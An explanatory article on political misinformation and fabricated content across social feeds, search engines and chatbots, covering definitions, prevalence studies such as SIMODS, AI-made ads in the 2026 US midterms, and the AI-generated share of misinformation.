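# Political Misinformation and Fabricated Content on AI-Powered Information Platforms

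## What counts as political misinformation and what a platform can do about it

Political misinformation is false or misleading information about elections, candidates, parties, governments or public policy. It is much older than the internet, but it now circulates on social media feeds, search engines and chatbots such as ChatGPT, where artificial intelligence (AI) chooses, ranks, summarises or writes what people see. The companies that run these services can respond with measures ranging from linking to an official source to deleting a post, all of which can also be applied to legitimate speech by mistake.

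The apparent size of the problem depends on what one counts as misinformation. Among widely seen posts on five contested topics, Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* found that the share containing misinformation ranged from about 1% on LinkedIn to 25% on TikTok. The fact-checkers had to agree on categories before they could produce these figures.

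### Four kinds of political statement

Some political statements are plainly false and can be refuted with a single source. On 18 August 2025 President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that the United States was "now the only Country in the World" to use mail-in voting. Sherman (2025), in *Fact-checking Trump's claim the U.S. is the 'only country'*, compared this with a count by International IDEA, a Sweden-based organisation that promotes democracy, which found that 34 countries or territories allow postal voting, 12 for all voters and 22 for some.

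A misleading statement can pass that kind of check. In 2025 the British government announced that the National Health Service had delivered 3.6 million additional appointments in Labour's first eight months in office, and the health secretary called this a "massive increase". Chote (2025), chair of the UK Statistics Authority, confirmed the number in *Letter from Sir Robert Chote to Helen Morgan MP NHS appointment statistics*. But the announcement left out older figures, which the fact-checking charity Full Fact obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Its *New data reveals rise in NHS appointments hailed by government is smaller* shows that the same measure had risen by 4.2 million in the equivalent period a year earlier. The new rise was 7.7%, after rises of 10.1% and 8%. A listener would naturally conclude from the announcement that growth had sped up, although it had slowed.

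Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines a message as misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages departs from the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual sentences are true. Yi then classified 2,052 fact-checked misleading messages by how they misled, using a language model to propose labels and human annotators to verify them. Unsupported inference, exaggeration and omission together accounted for about two thirds of the messages, while fabrication or alteration accounted for 330, or 16%. Even a perfect detector of fabricated or altered content would therefore have missed most of these messages. Fact-checkers choose what to examine, and politicians or candidates were the source of 44% of the wider collection, so these proportions describe what fact-checkers pick up, not everything in circulation.

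Fabricated content presents invented events, documents, people or speech as real. In the last days of Ireland's 2025 presidential campaign, a Facebook account posted a video styled as a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. In it, an AI version of a real newsreader falsely reported that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, an AI version of Connolly confirmed it "with great regret", and an AI version of a real correspondent said the election was off. The video was a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Fabricated content can also be plain text. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 news stories for outlets around the world.

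Opinions and predictions form a separate category because no evidence available today could prove them wrong. One example is the prediction that a rival's tax plan will ruin the country. Chote, the statistics regulator, confirmed the 3.6 million but declined to say whether it was "massive", because his office did not seek to be "a mediator in political debate". PolitiFact, the American site for which Sherman writes, similarly checks only statements that contain a verifiable fact, and Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checking* quotes its rule as "We don't check opinions". The European Union's code on disinformation also covers only what is verifiably false or misleading. *PCoT* (2025) interprets this as excluding opinions and unproven theories unless the speaker means to mislead.

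The line is easier to state than to apply. The health secretary's announcement combines a true number, a misleading implication and a matter of opinion in one sentence. Full Fact supplied a comparison that undercut the announcement's adjective, while the regulator addressed only the number. Science Feedback needed an extra category, "borderline", for posts that feed a misleading narrative without making an outright false claim, such as one insinuating that Jewish and Ukrainian people secretly control the Polish government.

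### Why a post does not reveal its author's intent

Many writers reserve "misinformation" for honest mistakes and use "disinformation" for deliberate deceit. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, follow that scheme and add "mal-information", which is true material used to do harm. Specialists do not all define misinformation this way. *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) cites a survey of 150 misinformation researchers in which 43% defined it simply as false and misleading information, while 30% added that people spread it unintentionally.

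The narrower definition is hard to apply because a file alone doesn't show whether the person who posted it meant to deceive. In October 2026 two videos that appeared to involve AI attacked Sherrod Brown and James Talarico, Democratic candidates for the US Senate. One of them used the name and photograph of a real former intern of Brown's, who said the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that the Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill traced the videos to a probable Russian network, partly because they resembled its earlier clips and partly because the accounts that shared them had shared its material before. A voter in Ohio who believed the Brown video and passed it on would have posted the same file, but without that account history.

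For this reason Science Feedback, whose fact-checkers judged thousands of posts in isolation, stopped trying to separate misinformation from disinformation and counted both as "mis/disinformation". The word "misinformation" also covers both when used in its broad sense, which is any false or misleading information, whatever the spreader's motive. Disinformation is then the part that someone spreads to deceive or to profit, and calling something disinformation requires evidence beyond the post, such as a pattern across accounts, a payment, or a leaked instruction.

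### Where AI acts on the three kinds of platform

In a **feed**, AI decides which posts a person sees and in what order. X, formerly Twitter, has published a description of how its "For You" feed does this. The system gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. A model derived from Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI, then estimates how likely this particular user is to engage with each post, for example by liking it or replying to it. Each probability gets a weight, and the sum fixes the post's place:

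score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* dates the release of this code to 20 January 2026. The ranking formula has no term for accuracy, so a false post that provokes many replies can outrank a correction that draws few, unless another part of the system intervenes.

**Search engines** have long used AI to rank pages, and now also use it to write a summary above them. According to Google, a model turns the user's question into several related queries, the ordinary ranking system retrieves pages for them, and the model writes a response from those pages, with links. The summary can be wrong because the retrieved pages are wrong or because the model misstates accurate ones. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns users that these summaries "can and will make mistakes" and advises them to click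 through to the sources.

A **chatbot** writes the whole answer, so the user reads one reply instead of choosing among ten links. Its language model draws on patterns from its training data and often on a web search. In tests that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, ran between February and August 2026, popular chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories. Ahmed reports that most of them could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves. The three types overlap. For example, X users can ask Grok, underneath a post in the feed, whether the post is true.

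### Notice, judge, respond

Whatever the platform, dealing with a piece of misinformation takes three steps. Someone or something must notice the item, judge it, and respond.

Meta, which owns Facebook, acted on an AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting the presidential race after a newspaper, the *Irish Independent*, contacted it. Meta correctly judged that the account broke its rule against impersonating people and organisations, and removed the account, the harshest response available. The removal came too late for people who had already watched the video. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) found that the video had been up for almost 12 hours by then and had drawn almost 30,000 views.

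Platforms can also learn of possible misinformation from user reports, software that scans new posts, regulators or researchers. The company's own staff, outside fact-checkers, ordinary users, an AI model or some mixture of these may then judge the post. Platforms often prefer rules that don't require them to decide whether a post is true. In the Irish case, the impersonation rule required Meta to establish only that the account did not belong to RTÉ.

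A platform's possible responses range from mild to severe. Suppose that on election day a post spreads in the fictional town of Eastmere: "Power cut! All polling stations here close at 5 p.m." The stations are actually open until 8 p.m.

| Response | What happens to the post | What the reader experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Promote better sources | Nothing; it stays where it was | The election office's opening hours appear at the top of the feed or search page, and the reader may or may not connect them with the rumour |
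| Add context | It stays up with a correction beneath it | The reader meets the rumour and the true closing time together, with a link to the election office |
| Label | It stays up with a short tag, such as "false information" | The reader gets a warning but has to look elsewhere for the right time |
| Demote | It stays up, but the feed shows it to fewer people | Most people never see it; someone who visits the author's page still does, with no hint that anything is wrong |
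| Remove | It disappears, sometimes along with the account | The reader cannot find it, does not learn the true closing time, and may still receive a screenshot from a friend |

A measure can be severe toward a post without being useful to readers. Added context leaves the author's words unchanged and is the only one of the five measures that corrects the rumour where people read it. Removal is the most severe for the author, but it gives voters no information about the rumour. It is also hard to complete. X took down the first posts carrying the videos of Brown and Talarico and suspended the users, but MPR News notes that copies remained online, some with hundreds of shares.

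A wrong judgement does more harm when the platform's response is harsher. Suppose the power cut was real and one station did close early. A reader who saw the official hours at the top of the page could still read the post and ask about it. Demotion or removal would have hidden a true and urgent warning from the people who needed it, and the author might not have known about a demotion.

Platforms can combine these measures. The EU's code, which became part of the Union's law on online platforms in 2025, commits its signatories both to promote trustworthy sources and to reduce the amplification of misleading content. The measures work differently outside a social media feed. A search engine can rank a page lower or withhold its AI summary. A chatbot usually has no post to label or demote, so it responds to misinformation through its answer. It can give the official closing time, cite the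 election office, decline to answer, or repeat the rumour.

### Who decides what is true

The Eastmere rumour is an easy case because everyone accepts that an election office sets the hours. Many political claims have no such accepted authority to settle them. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) contrasts misinformation with sexual or violent content, on which there is at least a baseline of consensus. Whether a claim misleads depends on its context, and showing that it does requires good contrary evidence, which may not exist yet. For example, the older figures on NHS appointments were unpublished when the government made its announcement. Someone must still decide whether a claim is misleading, and in politics many people distrust whoever does.

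Companies that make these decisions themselves have faced advertiser boycotts, user complaints and political pressure, whether they acted or not. Handing the decision to professional fact-checkers shifts the dispute to the fact-checkers. In *When ‘Fact-Checkers’ Are Weaponized Partisan Public Relations*, a conservative opinion piece, Graham (2025) objects that PolitiFact had published 1,124 checks of Donald Trump and rejects its claim to be non-partisan. PolitiFact says it checks all sides but checks the party in power more often. The tally cannot settle the dispute, because it would be high if PolitiFact were biased but also if Trump made more false claims that drew attention, and the two sides share no neutral count of falsehoods to compare it with. A critique from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank, argues that many fact-checkers treat their own beliefs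 as facts and that their profession's code of principles never defines "fact".

Governments are an even more contentious choice because they are parties to many of the disputes. Abbas and colleagues counted 71 new laws, policies and proposals on false or harmful online information in 2025, up from 11 in 2016. Courts in India and Mongolia have struck down measures that let authorities determine what is true. Since 2023, new rules have increasingly dealt with platforms' systems and the origin of content rather than individual claims.

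Two newer arrangements are meant to work without a single authority. Community Notes, which began at Twitter, shows a user-written correction only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Language models can assess claims faster than any newsroom could, but a company trains the model and chooses the sources it consults, and users who distrust that company have little reason to accept the model's assessments. A platform cannot avoid making judgments by doing nothing, because a feed has to put some post first and a chatbot has to respond somehow when a voter in Eastmere asks what time the polls close.

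## How much of what people see is misleading

Prevalence is the share of a stated body of content, or of the views it receives, that is misinformation. Published estimates range from under 1% to about 25%. Much of that gap comes from differences in what researchers count as misleading and what total they divide it by. Dividing by all the time people spend on media gives a far smaller number than dividing by posts about vaccines and war, even for the same people in the same week.

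### How SIMODS measured six platforms

The figures of 1% for LinkedIn and 25% for TikTok come from SIMODS, a study of six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain by Science Feedback and partner fact-checkers. They tried to estimate what people come across in ordinary use. In an earlier pilot, the company TrustLab instead searched for terms associated with disinformation and counted the false results, which shows how easily people who look for disinformation will find it.

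The team drew up about 100 search terms per language on five topics: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral words such as "migrants". The rest were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". The October 2025 collection contained about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views. The team then used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to remove celebrity gossip, sport and other off-topic material from a random sample of 20,000 posts per platform and language.

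From what remained, the team sampled 500 posts per platform and country, giving each post a chance in proportion to its views. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000, so the results describe what people watched and read more than what people posted. One fact-checker labelled every post and a second independently labelled a fifth of them. The two agreed on 85% of the posts they both labelled, and they settled the others by discussion. They often disagreed about whether a post was credible or merely unverifiable, as an opinion is. That dispute makes no difference to the result, because both labels count as legitimate content in the formula:

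prevalence = misinformation ÷ (misinformation + credible + unverifiable)

| Platform | Misinformation (95% interval) | "Problematic" content |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) | 43.2% |
| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) | 33.6% |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) | 27.0% |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 31.8% |
| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) | 16.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) | 4.1% |

The last column also counts abusive posts, such as hate speech and spam, and "borderline" posts, which rely on insinuation. Its denominator is larger too, so subtracting one column from the other doesn't give the share of posts in these added categories. The figures for TikTok imply that about 19% of relevant posts were misinformation, just under 20% were borderline and between 4% and 5% were abusive.

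The pooled percentages also combine countries with very different results. TikTok's percentage was about 39% in France, 17% in Spain and no more than about 12% in Poland.

Much of this material has little to do with politics. Health accounted for 43% of the misinformation posts, and the most common false message in the sample was that diet or folk remedies can treat major diseases. On Instagram, about 80% of the misinformation was about health. National politics, which includes claims about elections and new laws, made up 12% across the six platforms. Under a broader definition of politics that also includes the war in Ukraine (23%), migration (8%) and climate (6%), about half of the misinformation was political.

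### How firm the 25% is

Sampling error is the easiest uncertainty to calculate. If the true share is 25% and researchers draw 500 posts at random, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.038

or about 4 percentage points either way. That would apply to TikTok in a single country. Pooling four countries gives the narrower interval in the table, which also allows for disagreement between fact-checkers.

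Neither interval accounts for the choice of keywords. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, estimated the effect of that choice with data from the project's first wave, in spring 2025. They drew a new list at random from the original keywords, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculated prevalence from the posts those keywords had retrieved. They did this 500 times. TikTok's interval widened from 17.9–22.6% to 12.6–25.5%. For TikTok in French, the new interval was 23–53%.

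The estimate for TikTok rose from about 20% in the first wave, published as Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025), to 25% in the second. The newer figure lies inside the wider range for the spring, so the choice of search terms might account for the rise. But both waves used the same search framework and would share much of any error it caused, so the change over time is probably more reliable than either estimate.

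Resampling the keywords cannot correct for bias in the keyword list, and this list was biased. The fact-checkers kept an ambiguous or misinformation-related term only if a viral false post appeared among its first 20 search results. This rule helped them find contested material, but it probably raised the measured share of misleading posts, by an unknown amount. Half the keywords do not necessarily retrieve half the posts, because far more people write "migrants" than "remigration". Recalculating prevalence from the neutral keywords alone would be an obvious check, but outsiders cannot do this because the platforms' access rules stop the team from publishing which keyword retrieved which post.

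Differences in sampling also weaken comparisons between platforms. LinkedIn supplied a random sample of its posts, whereas the team could download Facebook and Instagram posts only from verified accounts or ones with large followings. A difference of a few points between two platforms may reflect differences like these, but the gap between LinkedIn and TikTok would be harder to explain this way.

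Prevalence depends even more on which posts are counted in the total. When Amarasinghe and colleagues divided by every post in the spring sample, including off-topic posts the filter had missed, the prevalence of misinformation on TikTok fell from 20.1% to 11.2%. Even that sample contained only posts found by searching for contested topics, so it would exclude most dance videos and football clips. Suppose that a tenth of what someone sees on TikTok concerns public affairs, and a quarter of that tenth is misinformation. That misinformation makes up 2.5% of everything the person sees. If 12% of it concerns national politics, as in the pooled sample, false or misleading claims about national politics make up 0.3% of the feed. The tenth is only an assumption, but the example shows how the same feed can produce figures of 25% and 0.3%, depending on which posts are in the total and which misinformation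 is counted.

### Studies that start from people's whole media diet

Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, measured fake news as a share of all time spent on media, which is about the widest denominator possible. They combined panels that recorded the television, computer and phone use of representative samples of Americans from 2016 to 2018. The average adult spent 460 minutes a day on media, about 400 of them on content unrelated to news. The researchers counted as fake news the time spent on 98 websites that earlier researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had identified as deceptive, low-quality or extremely partisan. This was 0.15% of all media time, or about 41 seconds a day.

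Those 41 seconds were also about 1% of the time Americans spent on news. Most news viewing was on television, and Americans spent only about ten minutes a day on online news, so the 41 seconds were roughly 7% of their online news time.

Other studies of the period with similarly narrow denominators found similar shares. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a 2024 review by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, reports that untrustworthy sites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. It also cites a 2019 study by Grinberg and colleagues, which found that such sites supplied 6.7% of the political links that Twitter users saw during that campaign. The share falls again when the denominator includes links on any subject. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* found that about 0.47% of more than 16 million tweets with links from September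 2021 pointed to a site that NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, scored as unreliable.

These studies all used ratings of whole websites. This overstates the problem by counting accurate articles on unreliable sites, and understates it by missing the falsehoods that reliable outlets sometimes publish and the many false posts that contain no link. For example, the method would miss a TikTok video in which someone makes a false claim to the camera without linking to a website. In SIMODS, people judged individual posts, which suits video platforms much better. The older American percentages are therefore weak evidence that TikTok's figure is too high.

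Studies that follow individual people can also show how unevenly exposure to misinformation is distributed. In the 2016 Twitter data, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious sites. The average member of that 1% therefore saw about 400 times as many of these links as the average user outside it. Budak and colleagues list similar results. On YouTube, 6.3% of users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020, and less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. Sharing is also concentrated. *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024) describes a study of "supersharers", a group that played an outsized part in spreading fake news on Twitter around the 2020 election.

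When exposure is this uneven, an average describes almost nobody. Large totals can also mislead. Russian operatives' posts reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, a widely reported number, but by one estimate they made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their feeds. Public engagement is also a poor guide to what people see. In one American study, 7.0% of clicks on links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times went to fake news sites, against 2.5% for a representative set of links. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, far more than researchers have measured.

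It is unclear whether exposure on today's video feeds is as concentrated. The user-level figures above date from 2016 to 2020 and come from Twitter, YouTube and the open web. SIMODS recorded how many views each post received but not who viewed it. TikTok's 25% could mean that most French or Slovak users see a moderate amount of misinformation, or that a minority see a great deal.

Most of the user-level research comes from the United States and a few countries in western Europe. Budak and colleagues warn that the problem may be worse elsewhere, partly because platforms invest less in moderating other languages. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) offers some support for this. It compares 77 countries and finds that people in richer countries get a smaller share of their news from outlets of low or mixed credibility.

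### Whether low exposure means little harm

Budak and colleagues argue that the effects are likely to be small for most people. Persuasive messages generally need repetition to have even a brief effect, other news competes with them, and changes of opinion tend to fade. Exposure to the Russian accounts on Twitter was not associated with changes in voters' attitudes or behaviour. Budak and colleagues think the danger lies with the small groups who consume a great deal of misinformation and often hold extreme views already, and that platforms should be held accountable for serving those groups.

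Other researchers think this understates the threat. Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'* describes a "vigorous debate" in which a commentary in *Nature*, published in the same issue as the review by Budak and colleagues, called online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. Laboratory experiments have done little to resolve the debate, because many of them show people an unrealistic mix of news. *The news we use*, a review of the materials in such experiments, found that 35.8% of studies used equal numbers of true and false items. In one experiment it cites, people who saw mostly real news were worse at spotting the fake items than people who saw mostly fake news. Falsehoods may therefore be harder to spot when they are rare, which makes low exposure weaker evidence of low harm.

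A broader objection concerns what the low estimates count. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, studied 13,206 links from when COVID-19 vaccines first became available. Allen and Watts had also worked on the study that put fake news at 0.15% of the American media diet. In experiments with 18,725 participants, the researchers measured how such material changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to extend the estimates to the remaining links, then accounted for how many people had seen each one.

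COVID-19 links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more persuasive per view than accurate stories that encouraged doubt about the vaccines, but far fewer people saw them. One accurate story, in a reputable newspaper, about a doctor who died shortly after his injection drew several times as many views as all the flagged links combined. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) reports that the unflagged material had 46 times the total impact of the flagged links and may have lowered vaccination intentions by 2.3 percentage points. Dividing 2.3 by 46 gives an effect of about 0.05 points for the flagged links. The researchers' rough conversion of the 2.3 points into about 3 million unvaccinated people is less certain, because they measured stated intentions, not actual vaccinations.

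This evidence suggests that a study counting only proven falsehoods, or only notorious websites, can find very little misinformation and still miss most of the harm. The "borderline" category in SIMODS is meant to capture some of what such studies miss. Politics has plenty of similar material. Allen cites a story about military ballots found in the rubbish, most of them votes for Trump, which she describes as the most popular on Facebook in the run-up to the 2020 election. The story was true, but the headline left out that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

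The vaccine result is hard to apply to elections. During a pandemic, researchers could treat a fall in willingness to be vaccinated as a harm and add it up. They cannot treat a change in voting intention the same way, because legitimate campaigning also aims to change votes. A story that makes readers more sceptical is also not necessarily misleading. A newspaper may have good reason to report a death after vaccination, and a measure that covered every true story with an unwelcome effect would include a lot of ordinary journalism.

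### What is known about politicians as a source

Prevalence studies provide little information about politicians. SIMODS excluded the accounts of politicians and parties when it compared accounts that repeatedly post misinformation with credible ones and found that the former usually draw more engagement per follower. Politicians' and parties' posts could still enter the sample that produced the 25% figure, but the published results do not show how many did. Lists of unreliable websites miss politicians almost entirely. When a reputable newspaper reports Trump's false claim about mail-in voting, a visit to the article counts as reliable news, even if the article does not correct him.

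The best available figure for politicians' share is Yi's 44%, which covers only messages that fact-checkers chose to examine. Their share of everything that circulates could be much lower. But a false claim by a president reaches people through television, newspapers and other users' posts as well as the president's own account. Budak and colleagues cite research on how media and political elites expose people to misinformation. Reissman's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Misinformation Online* lists less amplification by those elites among the review's recommendations. None of this is an estimate of how much political misinformation starts with politicians.

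### Data that only the platforms hold

Many of these gaps exist because outside researchers, unlike the companies, don't know what each user saw. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, entitles researchers who study certain risks to society to request publicly available data. From December 2024, Science Feedback used it to ask all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language. Only LinkedIn provided one. TikTok and YouTube gave access to research tools that allow keyword searches but not random sampling. X refused in January 2025, saying the project did not meet the law's requirements, and by February 2026 it had not replied to an appeal or to a second application. The team had to search Facebook and Instagram by hand in Meta's research library.

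A random sample with view counts would remove the keyword problem and supply the missing denominator by showing how much of a feed concerns public affairs. To learn whether the same people keep seeing the misinformation, researchers also need records of individual users' exposure, with their identities protected. Independent panels are a poor substitute because they typically miss what people see inside mobile apps.

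Measuring harm requires even more cooperation from platforms. The most direct test is to change what some randomly chosen users see and compare them with everyone else, which is very hard to do without the company that controls the feed. Budak and colleagues ask platforms to take part in such experiments, especially among the users who consume the most false and extreme content. Because the companies decide which researchers to work with and which data to release, they have considerable influence over what the public can learn about them.

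## How much political content is fabricated, and by whom

No one has a complete count of fabricated political content. Researchers have counted things that are easier to find, such as campaign ads that use AI, but these only partly overlap with fabrication. A count of AI-made ads includes some that may deceive nobody and leaves out deceptive content made without AI, such as an old photograph with a false caption, which can mislead thousands of people.

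### AI-made ads in the 2026 US midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising in the United States, published its first count of AI-made ads for the midterm campaign in May 2026. By 11 October it had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI, and sponsors had spent more than $137 million on them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaign. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts the final total at $187 million, a figure from the journalism institute Poynter.

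| Count in 2026 | Ads found | Spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads that disclosed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The party shares include allied groups as well as candidates. The May percentages come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the October ones from Greenwood (2026), *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. By October Republicans also accounted for 88% of the spending. Deck puts their share of the ads in the whole campaign at 90%. That would be a sharp late rise from 81% if the figure counts ads, but almost no change from 88% if it actually refers to spending. Travis Ridout, a co-director of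 the Wesleyan project, attributes the imbalance to Republicans viewing the technology more favourably.

*Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) cites an estimate from the tracking company AdImpact of more than $10 billion for all campaign advertising by late October. The $137 million in AI-made ads that Wesleyan had found was roughly 1.4% of that total.

The counting method affects these numbers. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) found ads that use AI through news reports, searches for AI disclaimers, and checks for AI visuals in the advertising the project already tracks. It then used AdImpact's estimate of the spending on each ad, so an ad with two seconds of AI footage adds its whole budget to the total.

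The researchers call the result an undercount, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and skilful AI work is hard to spot. They find ads partly by searching for disclaimers, so the ads they missed probably lack them, and the true share that disclosed AI was probably lower than 27%. The share may have fallen from 48% to 27% because campaigns became less open, or because the researchers became better at finding ads without disclaimers.

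The tally also covers only paid advertising, so it excludes unpaid videos that can reach a large audience. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* notes that fans made many of the AI videos that raised the profile of Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. Pratt then shared them on his own accounts.

### From stock footage to invented speech

Some of the 220 ads use AI to generate shots, such as a handshake, that a campaign would once have bought from a stock library. Others show fantasy scenes that viewers are unlikely to mistake for real events. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes Pratt appearing as Batman and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor of California, appearing as a gladiator in a packed arena. In New York, Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, released an ad about a Tooth Fairy who could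 no longer afford to pay children.

Attack ads more often put a real opponent into an invented scene. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) describes one from Ohio in which a lifelike Sherrod Brown lingers at the end of a birthday party, stabbing at the leftover cake, until a narrator tells him the party is over. The scene is a visual metaphor for a politician who won't retire. A newspaper cartoonist could have drawn it, but readers would recognize a cartoon as invented.

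*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes ads that are harder to classify. A group allied with Senate Republicans ran ads that showed Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia having beauty treatments, without mentioning AI. The ads mocked his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup, so viewers who thought the footage was real might still be right about the spending. In Michigan, an ad from a group called Front Line Action used a fabricated family photograph of the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed and showed him playing a board game with cards such as "Celebrate 9/11". The group said the ad was based on his public statements and documented records.

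Some campaigns have used AI to show opponents giving speeches they never gave. In Pennsylvania, an AI version of Governor Josh Shapiro said that AI had made the ad, "thanks to big, beautiful data centers". In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign showed James Talarico scrawling in a Bible and reciting a creation story in which God is non-binary. Rogelberg calls this monologue fabricated, whereas Dale Leal reports that it quotes Talarico's past remarks in an invented setting. The two accounts may be compatible, since an ad can misrepresent Talarico by combining his real words into a speech he never gave. Outside groups also attacked him. PolitiFact found six AI ads by one of them, Citizens for Sanity, that mocked him by showing a lifelike double in events that never happened.

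Whether an ad discloses its use of AI does not show whether it is deceptive. The El-Sayed ad carried both a written and a spoken notice, and Paxton's had one that appeared after 20 seconds. An ad with an AI-generated handshake and no notice, however, misleads nobody about anything important. The 73% figure for ads without a disclaimer therefore measures nondisclosure, and the published totals do not show how many ads were deceptive. Voters do seem to object to invented speech. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said.

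### Invented reporters and borrowed bylines

A campaign ad usually has a sponsor whom voters can hold responsible, but covert operations hide their sponsors. The Iranian operatives mentioned earlier, whose use of ChatGPT was reported by OpenAI in October 2026, concealed their identities by inventing seven reporters. An editor or reader often judges an unfamiliar story partly by who wrote it, so a reporter who seems to have published elsewhere can make an invented event more credible. Each story an outlet accepts also makes the next one easier to place.

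The operation's almost 100 stories are only those OpenAI detected on its own service. OpenAI cannot see what operatives write with models they download and run themselves, and the count does not measure how many people read or believed the stories.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues, 2025) compared articles from a Russian-linked site before and after it adopted AI tools. With the tools, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

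False bylines also appear on sites with no known link to a government. Deck quotes an investigation by the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn, which found that centraljersey.com had author pages for at least three journalists, one of whom worked for a public radio station, with stories they had not written and photographs of other people. The motive could simply be to make money from advertising on a site that is cheap to fill, but readers cannot easily tell such a site from one that a foreign government runs.

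### The AI-made share of misinformation

Science Feedback also recorded how much of the misinformation in its study of six platforms was AI-made. The share was 24% on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. Across all the platforms, only 16.5% of this material carried a visible label saying so. Multiplying the AI share by the prevalence of misinformation gives AI-made misinformation as a share of the relevant posts:

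TikTok: 0.24 × 25% ≈ 6%

YouTube: 0.19 × 12.3% ≈ 2.3%

Health was the largest topic on both platforms, and the examples include AI avatars posing as doctors. National politics made up 12% of misinformation overall. If it made up the same share of AI-made misinformation, AI-made misinformation about national politics would account for about 0.7% of the relevant posts on TikTok. This is a rough estimate, because AI may not be equally common in every topic.

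An older study of X found much less. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 91,452 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that had received a Community Note. They used a language model to identify the posts whose notes described AI-made content, and found 4,577, or about 5%.

The researchers' own validation makes that 5% less secure than it looks. Three assistants reviewed 400 of the posts. On average they saw AI content in 75% of the posts that the model had classed as AI-made, but also in 22% of the others. Because the others are so numerous, applying the assistants' rates to the whole collection gives a very different share:

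0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.22 ≈ 0.25

That is about 25%, five times the published figure. The assistants may well have flagged too many posts, and their agreement with one another was modest, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, the gap between 5% on X and 24% on TikTok can't be read as growth over time, because the two studies covered different platforms, selected posts differently, and may have defined AI-made content differently.

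Drolsbach and Pröllochs also used a language model to classify 1,500 AI-made misleading posts on X and 1,500 other misleading posts by topic. Entertainment made up 30% of the AI-made posts and 17% of the others. Health made up only 2% of the AI-made posts and 9% of the others. This is the opposite of the pattern on TikTok and YouTube, partly because Science Feedback searched for health but not for entertainment. Politics made up about the same share of both groups, with a difference of no more than two percentage points.

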